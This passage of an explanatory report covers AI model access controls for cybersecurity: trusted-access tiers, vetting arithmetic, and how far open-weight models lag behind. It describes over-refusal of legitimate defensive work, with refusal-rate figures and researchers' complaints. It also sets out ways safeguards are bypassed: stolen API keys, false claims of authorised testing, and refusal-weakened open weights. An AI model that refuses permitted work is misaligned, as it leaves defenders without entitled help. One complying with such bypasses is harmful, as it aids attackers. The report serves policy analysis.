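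NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the paper as a request for views on how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little supervision. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

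In mid-November, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) was still collecting comments on the project. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, says the centre will summarise the responses but leaves open whether it will build a demonstration. (The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, in place of "AI".) Companies therefore have no finished standard from this project to follow. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents isn't binding, but that its frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what customers require from suppliers.

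NIST argues that companies can act now, because existing standards can provide short-lived credentials for a specific service. Newer standards are more precise. Rich Authorization Requests, for example, let a program ask for a detailed permission instead of a broad category of access. Other standards, still under development, are meant to reduce permissions as one agent passes work to another. NIST considers consumer agents harder to manage, because a shop or bank has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer.

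### Delay, fatigue and ageing lists

Automatic checks add little delay. Zhou measured about 0.6 milliseconds for all the checks on one call, while a typical MCP call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Waiting for a person takes much longer. If the agent finishes a patch at midnight and the maintainer reads it at nine, users remain exposed to the flaw for nine more hours. For most flaws, that delay is probably acceptable if it prevents a bad release, but it is harder to accept when attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

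Approval also takes attention. A maintainer who receives 40 requests a day and needs three minutes to read each one will spend two hours on them. NIST compares the careless approvals that result to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until the person accepts one. It warns that people who approve requests out of habit no longer provide the accountability that approval was meant to ensure.

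The best remedy is to ask less often. The policy above requires the maintainer's approval only twice per release, because the other tools can do little harm within their limits. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a series of actions in advance. These suit predictable work, but the agent has to ask again if it finds something that changes the plan. ASD's ACSC suggests letting several agents approve actions of moderate risk. This saves human attention but adds little protection if the agents share a model.

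Allow lists become less accurate over time, because an update can let a read-only tool change data. OpenAI recommends blocking any new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. An approved web address can also pass to a new owner, so each entry should have an expiry date.

Pinning each tool to one version prevents unexpected changes, but the agent may keep using a version with a known vulnerability while the update waits for review. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. These require negligible computation, but the estimate doesn't include the time someone would spend reading the updates. Zhou suggests reducing the work by letting certificates accept a range of versions, but this would also let in versions that nobody has reviewed.

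Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security, since each extra tool or data source gives attackers another way in. But OpenAI warns that if controls make legitimate work difficult, they can push people towards less controlled alternatives. For example, a maintainer tired of refusals might run the agent on their own laptop under their own account, where most of these layers wouldn't apply.

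## How do AI developers vet users for advanced security capabilities?

An owner's controls on an agent do not help when the owner is the attacker, but if the agent uses a hosted model, the model's developer can still refuse to assist. The main developers now restrict the general public's use of their models for the most dangerous security work. They relax their safeguards for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, through trusted access programmes.

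### Two ways to withhold help

A blocking classifier is a separate model that screens requests and outputs and stops those it classifies as dangerous. According to Cycode, a security company that uses Claude, Anthropic blocks two categories of activity. The first is prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which has little or no defensive purpose and which Anthropic blocks for everyone. The second is high-risk dual use, such as exploiting a vulnerability, which users can get approval to do.

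Developers can send a blocked request to another model instead of ending the conversation. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it sent risky security requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

The other method is refusal training. The developer trains the main model to decline some requests and answer others, and this behaviour becomes part of the model's parameters.

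A developer can set a classifier differently for each customer. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Fable 5.2, for the public, and Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Trained refusals are harder to adjust for one customer, so a developer may have to train another version of the model. OpenAI did this when it built GPT-5.6-Cyber from the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol.

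OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models responded to advanced security requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one exploit. These figures help distinguish the two methods. Daybreak is OpenAI's trusted access programme, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
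|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, without the outer safeguards | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no difference, so the model's own training must cause nearly all the refusals in this test. The result is weak evidence of how the outer safeguards affect ordinary defensive work, where OpenAI acknowledges that they sometimes block legitimate requests.

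### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first scheme for its most capable models, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries in June. Anthropic picked organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic admitted at the time that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and believed no other developer had either.

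A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers, all of which give access to Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
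|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

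Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work.

Red Team Access also requires evidence that the organisation does this kind of testing. A security firm can submit a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with neither can still apply if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in an independent source, and warns that a LinkedIn page or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

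Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), and the mass destruction of data. Help Net Security reports that Red Team users are still blocked in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients.

Login rules for Defense Access are becoming stricter. It initially allowed any multi-factor login, which requires something besides a password, and API keys that expired within seven days. From 15 December 2026, it will require a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key that responds only to the genuine website, and Anthropic's developer console will no longer accept API keys for this work. The higher tiers already have these rules and also require background checks, company-controlled devices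 and limits on outgoing network connections.

Anthropic has also widened the programme since October. At first, security firms could apply to serve clients only if their own staff ran the model and handed over finished work. By early December, Anthropic was also accepting applications for defensive products, provided customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Demand for Red Team Access was so high that reviews were taking longer than the two-week target.

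### OpenAI's Daybreak

Daybreak's two tiers divide the work in much the same way. Blue is for tasks such as malware analysis and checking patches, and Red is for penetration tests and exploit development. In August OpenAI said both were available to approved individuals and organisations, but by November individuals could apply only for Blue. A few individuals have access to Red as an exception.

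OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Its stricter account settings also turn off login by password or by codes sent by email or text message. Existing users had until 1 October to comply. Organisations apply through an administrator, and OpenAI may ask about their security work and intended use. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

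The amount of help a user gets depends on the model as well as the tier. These were OpenAI's rules at the end of November:

| Models | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
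| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Access with separate approval |

A person with only Blue approval therefore gets no extra help from OpenAI's newest general-purpose models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation needs separate approval and must pass a check of its security setup. The organisation's software must also connect from an approved internet address, so a thief couldn't use a stolen API key from an unapproved one.

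In both companies' programmes, most approved organisations still need an administrator to turn the access on for particular users or projects, so they can limit it to their security team. OpenAI's coding app also leaves the relaxed safeguards off until the user selects them. Customers can't resell Daybreak access or build it into products for other people.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected security professionals through its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes this as access without guardrails. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with a cyberattack, and monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding a user's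 instructions. Google planned to improve its safeguards using feedback from the first users, but as of 1 October had set no date for a wide release.

### What the tests by access tier measure

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 under its own tiers with CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges.

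| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The 34 successes are a success rate of 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports 67.6% for the model without any safeguards, so Red Team Access seems to remove almost all the obstacles the safeguards create in this test. Approved organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which scored higher on the same benchmark, at 76.3%.

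The Defense Access result is harder to interpret. This tier doesn't permit multi-stage attacks, so the 46 blocks are mostly what Anthropic intended. But all four attempts that weren't blocked succeeded. They may have involved easier challenges or steps that looked like ordinary defensive work.

Blocking all 50 attacks by users without approval is a strong result, but the sample is small enough that the true rate of unblocked attacks could be as high as about 6%. Real attackers also disguise their work, as GTG-1002 did. ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* points out that Anthropic, not an independent auditor, ran the test.

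OpenAI's completion measure reflects how readily a model complies more than how skilled it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber completes far more of the advanced requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol, using Blue access, did better on the standard version of ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a browser flaw into a full exploit. The same model can evidently refuse nearly every request in one set and still develop exploits in another setting, so a refusal rate depends heavily on which requests the developer chooses.

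Refusals can also hide a model's ability. In OpenAI's tests of exploits for known flaws in business software, GPT-6 Astra with Blue access scored zero because it refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of them.

These tests measure what each tier permits, not whether the right people are in it. A criminal who got Red Team Access by fraud would face the same safeguards as an honest tester, and presumably have the same 68% success rate. Judging the vetting would require knowing how many malicious applicants the developers accept and how many legitimate ones they reject.

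### An example with 10,000 applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a trusted access programme and 100 of them (1%) are malicious. The developer could use a lenient check or a strict one. The error rates here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious applicants wrongly accepted | 20% | 5% |
| Share of legitimate applicants wrongly rejected | 2% | 10% |
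| Malicious applicants accepted | 20 | 5 |
| Legitimate applicants rejected | 198 | 990 |
| Malicious share of everyone accepted | 0.21% | 0.06% |

With either check, almost all approved users are honest, mainly because almost all applicants are honest. A developer with poor checks could therefore truthfully report that over 99.7% of its approved users are legitimate.

The strict check rejects 15 more malicious applicants, but it also rejects 792 more legitimate ones, or about 53 for each additional malicious applicant. Of the 1,085 people it rejects, 91% are legitimate. The strict check may not be worthwhile for Defense Access, where the safeguards still block most attacks, but it may be for Red Team Access, where they block very few. Both Anthropic and OpenAI ask for more evidence at the higher tier.

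Monitoring has the same problem. Suppose that after the strict check, the developer's monitoring flags 90% of the remaining attackers and 1% of the legitimate users. It would flag four or five attackers and about 89 legitimate users, so roughly 95% of the flags would be wrong. Automatic bans would mostly punish legitimate users, which is a good reason to have people review the flags.

The example also leaves out some ways to get access. An attacker can avoid vetting by stealing an approved account, and one approved company may have dozens of users. Well-resourced attackers are probably much better than the average fraudster at passing the checks.

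### False identities and stolen accounts

Checking someone's identity doesn't reveal their intentions. The two university students in GTG-10007, for example, could presumably have shown genuine identity documents. An intelligence service could set up a real testing firm, wait a year and get credit for reporting a flaw. Some safeguards also rely on the applicant's word, since Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have the required security controls.

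Quick approval is a similar concern because it leaves little time to investigate a carefully prepared false application, although it benefits honest defenders. In a post by AppSec Santa (2026), a researcher describes how Claude's safeguards blocked their work one morning and Anthropic approved them for the CVP that afternoon. This happened under the earlier version of the programme, which had a single level of access. The researcher thought the system had worked properly, because Anthropic knew who they were the second time.

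Developers reply that identity checks are only one of several controls. Applicants for Red Team Access must prove that they work for a security firm, which GTG-1002 only had to claim when it used Claude. Both companies monitor approved users, and Anthropic can reduce or withdraw access at any time. A verified identity also gives investigators somewhere to start. Anthropic considers whether someone could force an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

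Attackers who use stolen accounts bypass the identity check. A French-speaking activist ran a campaign entirely on other people's API keys. Anthropic reports that the criminal GTG-50020 never reached the unreleased Claude model they were after, but did obtain working keys.

An API key that expires after seven days still gives an attacker plenty of time, so removing API keys improves security more than limiting how long they last. Anthropic recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to a service it already uses and receives a temporary credential.

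Hardware keys protect the login but not necessarily what happens afterwards. If malware controls an approved user's computer, it may be able to send requests through a session the user has already opened, and those requests would come from the right device and an approved internet address. The developer would then have to detect the misuse from the content of the requests, which is harder when the user is a penetration tester who routinely asks for help attacking systems.

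### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Security professionals complain that the safeguards block too much. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios in June that the company was deliberately conservative with Fable 5, and that some legitimate security work might be sent to the weaker model.

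The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report in which some researchers argue that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's figures support part of this complaint, since GPT-5.6 Sol still refused 98% of the advanced requests with Blue access. Independent researchers who need more access can't apply for Red, however good their record.

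Anthropic says most developers don't need special access because its public models can still review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. NEX Panamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética* reports that the company is also working to reduce false alarms during secure coding. OpenAI presents GPT-5.6-Cyber as a response to researchers whose requests GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing. The chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, an early user, says the new model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it doesn't show what a typical user experiences.

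Both developers warn that approved users may still have permitted work refused. Neither set of test results shows how often this happens, because both tests consist of aggressive requests that may be correct to block. Measuring how often permitted work is blocked would require a large set of ordinary defensive tasks and people to judge which ones each tier should allow.

### Monitoring confidential work

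To detect misuse, the developer needs to see what its users are doing. But a security team's requests may describe flaws nobody has patched, the layout of a private network or data from a recent break-in, so the developer's record of them could be very useful to a thief.

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, and the CVP normally requires that people can review the activity its automated systems flag. Anthropic plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud. This would reduce the number of copies outside the customer's control, but the product wasn't generally available in early December. Until it is, organisations that already have a data retention exemption can keep it, which protects their secrets but gives Anthropic less evidence if someone misuses the account.

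OpenAI covers data retention in a separate agreement, so Daybreak approval doesn't by itself stop the company from keeping data. Projects with zero retention can use GPT-6 Cyber only after setting up an additional system called Private Safety Processing. The Vanguard USA reports that customers can still opt out of having their Daybreak activity used to train models.

Monitoring also has to cover the agent, because a trustworthy user's agent can still go out of scope. OpenAI acknowledges that relaxed safeguards increase both this risk and the risk of deliberate misuse. It encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode that reviews actions needing extra permissions before the agent takes them, and recommends running security work on isolated machines.

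### Who chooses the defenders

Axios argues that selective access gives AI companies power over who can compete in cybersecurity. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security vendor with access may find flaws that its rivals can't, or build better products. The AI company sets the conditions for access and earns money from the customers it admits.

Anthropic's published criteria make its decisions somewhat more predictable but still leave it a lot of discretion. A rejected organisation can apply again after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic decides that application too. The US government helps review Specialized Access, which gives a public authority some say in the choice. For a power company in another country, however, this means that a foreign government helps decide whether its testers get the least restricted tools.

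Developers have mainly responded by admitting more people. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it expects many companies that do defensive work to qualify for Defense Access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

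The same August post describes a way to help customers without giving them direct access to the model. Since then, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because a malicious user can't steer the model.

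Giving users a finished report of a program's flaws still carries risk, because a list of unpatched flaws is useful to anyone who can attack the software. Someone could submit stolen code, or an open-source library that other people rely on, and then use a less restricted model to build exploits from the results. But the maintainer of a small library who only wants to know what to fix may find a report more useful than permission to run a penetration test.

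## Which security capabilities should be open to everyone?

Vetting users only makes sense for capabilities that are too risky to give to everyone, so developers must first decide which those are. In June 2025, ten months before Anthropic started Project Glasswing, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed a method based on "differential access", which means giving out capabilities in a way that helps defenders more than attackers.

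IAPS describes three approaches. A developer can promote access by opening a capability to everyone, or by helping particular defenders adopt it with discounts, training or early releases. It can manage access by checking users and giving some groups more access than others. Or it can deny access by default, admitting only a few defenders or, in the extreme case, only itself and governments. Even then, IAPS wants the developer to find a way to pass the benefits on.

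Which capabilities should be open to everyone depends partly on how capable the model is, which IAPS measures on a scale from AISI. Level 1 is equivalent to a technical person with little security knowledge, level 3 to a practitioner and level 6 to a well-resourced state. A model that reaches level 2 in one area and level 5 in another counts as level 5. IAPS uses capability as a stand-in for risk because real-world harm is much harder to estimate.

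The choice also depends on the defender's maturity, meaning how secure it is and how well it can use AI tools, and on its importance, meaning how many people depend on it. Apple scores highly on both. A water company is important but may have few security staff, so it would need extra help. An independent researcher may be very skilled, but fewer people depend on them directly. IAPS would prioritise Apple and the water company, then the researcher.

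Developers can also supply or withhold tools separately from the model. For example, everyone might be able to ask a model about network security, while only approved users get a version connected to a command line or a network traffic analyser. A defender could apply for an additional tool for a stated purpose. IAPS also suggests giving defenders a narrower model that is useful only for certain security tasks, though it says the methods for making one need more research.

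Withholding tools works best when the developer runs them. If users can connect their own tools to a hosted model, the developer has to rely on screening their requests. If they can download the model, the developer cannot control which tools they add.

### Applying the framework to four capabilities

The table applies these criteria to four kinds of security work.

| Capability | Benefit to a defender | Benefit to an attacker | Suitable approach |
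|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a known flaw | Understands what to patch first | Little beyond what is already public | Promote |
| Scanning one's own code | Finds flaws before others do | The same list, if the attacker can get the code | Promote for ordinary models, manage for the most capable |
| Writing an exploit for a test | Proves that a flaw is real and urgent | A working exploit | Manage |
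| Running an attack on a live network | Tests all the defences together | A completed attack | Deny by default, with exceptions for authorised tests |

Code scanning is hard to classify as open or restricted because a model can't verify that the code belongs to the user. Most software developers need some kind of scanning, and ordinary models find fewer unknown flaws than the most capable ones. An AI company can offer finished reports from its most capable models instead of direct access to them, as Anthropic does with Claude Security.

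IAPS proposes that AI developers block most users' requests for exploits but allow them from verified researchers, whose activity they would log more closely. Under IAPS's sample rules, a researcher may write an exploit to prove that a flaw exists but may not get a detailed plan for attacking a particular target.

For live attacks, IAPS suggests that the model's owner could run the test as a service, so the client would learn where its defences failed without using the model. But the client would have to let the model's owner into sensitive systems, and if a government ran the service, clients might worry that it would exploit the flaws it found. Anthropic and OpenAI are more permissive and let approved security firms run authorised penetration tests themselves.

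These classifications can change. IAPS says that once open-weight models match a developer's own model, restricting access no longer keeps much from attackers, so the developer may do better to promote access. The argument over exploit writing is therefore largely about how soon open-weight models will reach that level.

### The case for wide access

One argument for wide access is that there are many defenders. HackerOne, a service through which companies pay people to report flaws, had over a million registered users in 2021. Most were probably inactive, but IAPS thinks tens of thousands of skilled researchers could make good use of advanced tools. No developer has vetted nearly that many independent researchers.

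Vetting also excludes some people because of where they work. A small organisation may lack the required paperwork. Under IAPS's criteria, an applicant's location and ties to hostile countries count against it, although a hospital in a hostile country may run the same flawed software as one in London.

The other premise is that attackers can get capable models without applying for access. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hacking agents nearly as good as the best became available to everyone just as the best became restricted. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. Saxe expects a black market for access to such models to emerge, so attackers won't need their own hardware.

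If all of this is right, restrictions mostly stop defenders. The argument is strongest for independent researchers and small security firms, which could use better tools immediately. It is weaker for a school with nobody to install patches. The school would gain more if its software suppliers had access and fixed the flaws.

### The case for gating

The argument for gating, or limiting a capability to vetted users, has three premises:

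1. Exploits spread faster than patches.
2. A small group of vetted defenders can fix flaws on behalf of everyone else.
3. Attackers remain far enough behind for those fixes to arrive first.

The first premise is probably true, because an attacker can use one exploit against any number of computers, while every owner has to install the patch. IAPS reports that organisations take anywhere from a few days to several months to install a patch after its release. This range is broad and comes from industry articles, so it is only a rough guide. In the worst cases a flaw stays open for years, such as one that the NSA exploited from at least 2012 and that became public only in 2017.

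The second premise is true of widely used software. Apple had more than 2.35 billion active devices in early 2025, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. But a vetted outsider is unlikely to examine a booking system that a small company wrote for itself. That company needs access to a capable model or a supplier that has access.

The third premise is the most disputed, because it depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

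### The case for denial

Some uses of AI have so little defensive value that developers can refuse them to everyone. A company can defend itself without an agent that will extort money. It can test its backups by restoring them and its alarms with a harmless imitation of ransomware. Refusing to help deploy real ransomware therefore barely hinders defenders, so the case for refusing holds even if some attackers soon find help elsewhere.

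The case for restricting access is weaker when a developer withholds a broad ability because it is powerful. IAPS's example is a system that could give small criminal groups the abilities of a state. Such a system could also find many flaws for defenders. If only a few organisations have it and a hostile state then steals it or builds its own, everyone else will be unprepared, which IAPS calls an "offensive overhang".

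It therefore makes sense to prohibit particular uses, such as extortion, for everyone, and to manage access to general capabilities, such as exploit writing. But attackers can lie about their purpose, as GTG-1002 did.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best public estimate of the lag is from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, the same tests as earlier closed models. It estimated the lag as the time between each open-weight model's release and the release of closed models with similar results.

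One set of tests consisted of 70 short tasks, including finding flaws and breaking encryption. The tasks ranged from novice to expert level, but only eight were meant for an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older than V4-Pro.

The other tests were long attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. From the results, AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

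DeepSeek's result on the 32-step attack doesn't clearly fit that range. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at such work even when it was released. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations and can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked security skills or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

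AISI also made little effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so the results don't show how long it will take open-weight models to defeat well-defended organisations.

In its July assessment, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading US models at offensive work.

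#### GLM-5.3

AISI warned that its estimate might not apply to the large jump in ability that closed models made in April with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In August, an open-weight model matched at least part of that jump. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's next model and judge the model similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits.

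ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference too small to show that either model is better. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so GLM-5.3 was between four and five months behind on this test.

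Anthropic sells access to restricted models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But CAISI separately estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best US models across its cyber tests.

The lag also depends on the skill. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters on Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos 5, a model from June. Nobody had independently verified the results. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where the agent mostly confirms known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. The ExploitBench scores are much higher than Anthropic's 12% and 14%, probably because the benchmark also tracks how far a model gets, while Anthropic's figures count only complete exploits. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

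If those figures are right, an unvetted defender using GLM-5.3 can confirm flaws nearly as well as someone with Mythos 5, but an attacker using it is still worse at building exploits than one with Mythos 5. The CyberGym result is weaker evidence because the leading models have very similar scores on that test.

The best closed models have also improved since then. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by Irregular. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the two sets of attacks weren't identical.

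The lag is also measured from the best closed model, which few people may be allowed to use. Kumari points out that CAISI's comparison included US models available only to vetted users. Most defenders never had that four-month lead over GLM-5.3, and its release may have been the first time they could use a model that capable for exploit work.

### When a head start helps

Suppose vetted defenders get a new model on day 0, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears on day 150. For simplicity, assume attackers exploit a flaw on the day they get a capable enough model. The owner of a system with that flaw is then exposed from that day until the fix is installed. The fix times below are invented.

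| Situation | Time to find, patch and install | Exposure if everyone gets the model on day 0 | Exposure with gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A browser whose maker is vetted | 30 + 30 + 15 = 75 days | 75 days | None |
| A library in phones and routers whose maker is vetted | 30 + 60 + 180 = 270 days | 270 days | 120 days |
| A small company's own booking system, which no vetted user examines | 60 days | 60 days | 60 days, starting on day 150 |
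| The same booking system, but attackers get into the gated model on day 30 | 60 days | 60 days | 180 days |

Gating works very well for the browser, because every user has the fix 75 days before attackers get the open-weight model. It also helps the library's users, although many of them still have no fix when attackers get the model.

For the booking system, gating delays the company's exposure but doesn't shorten it, because the company can't begin its search until day 150, when attackers get the same ability. If attackers get into the gated model early, for example with stolen API keys, the company is worse off than under open release, because it is exposed from day 30 until it finishes its repairs on day 210.

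The length of the head start matters most for software that people update slowly. If the head start were ten months, the upper end of the lag AISI measured in 2025, all of the library's users would have the fix about 30 days before the open-weight model appeared. If it were four months, the last users to update would be exposed for about 150 days.

#### When the patch reveals the flaw

This calculation overstates the benefit of gating, because once a patch has made a flaw public, attackers may be able to exploit it with a weaker model they already have. Kumari describes an Anthropic test in which a researcher gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws. The smaller model combined them into an exploit after eight hours of work, which cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of the researcher's time.

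If attackers can do this as soon as a patch is public, the library's users are exposed for 180 days instead of 120, from day 90, when the maker publishes the patch, until day 270. Even the browser's users are exposed for the 15 days it takes to install the update.

Gating protects people while the flaw is secret, but a longer head start doesn't help those who are slow to install the patch. In this example, cutting the installation time from 180 days to 30 would reduce the exposure of the library's users by the same amount. A developer that restricts a model to gain time should also help owners install fixes, or much of that time will be wasted.

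The arithmetic is also a reason to loosen restrictions as open-weight models catch up. The case for withholding exploit writing at the level of Mythos Preview has been much weaker since August. There is still some reason for caution, because a hosted model is easier to use than one that needs powerful computers, and its developer can at least monitor requests. The case for restricting access to GPT-6 Cyber is stronger while no open-weight model has matched it.

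### Releasing a model's weights

A developer can open a closed model later, but it can't take back released weights because people will already have copies. AISI notes that the developer also can't add better safeguards after release, and calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible for models with dangerous abilities.

The safeguards in an open-weight model offer little protection. CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 says that anyone who runs such a model can get around its safeguards, however well they resist hostile prompts. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 refused an openly malicious request but complied 64% of the time when the user claimed to be an authorised tester. A version modified to weaken its refusals complied in every case. Several developers had published modified versions within days of the release.

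Z.ai took some precautions. In a statement reproduced by TraeAI, it acknowledged that the model's abilities create "clear dual-use risks" and announced a staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got the model first, in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners.

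Two weeks is enough to test a model but not to fix much of the software it can attack. If the partners had included the makers of the browser and the library in the example above, a 14-day head start would have cut the exposure from 75 days to 61 for the browser and from 270 to 256 for the library. In Z.ai's favour, it wasn't the first to reach this level. Glasswing's partners had been using Mythos Preview to fix flaws since April, so their software had a head start of over four months.

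Defenders have good reasons to want open weights. A security team can run the model on its own computers and search confidential code without sending anything to the model's developer. It can adapt the model to its own systems and keep using it even if the supplier changes or withdraws it. An organisation outside the US doesn't need approval from a US company or the US government. Researchers can also study the model's parameters directly, which some safety work requires.

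Lower cost is another advantage. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attacks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with the Claude models it tested. A small organisation could afford many more searches at the lower prices. But attackers pay the same prices, and *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that security researchers worry about how cheap advanced hacking is becoming.

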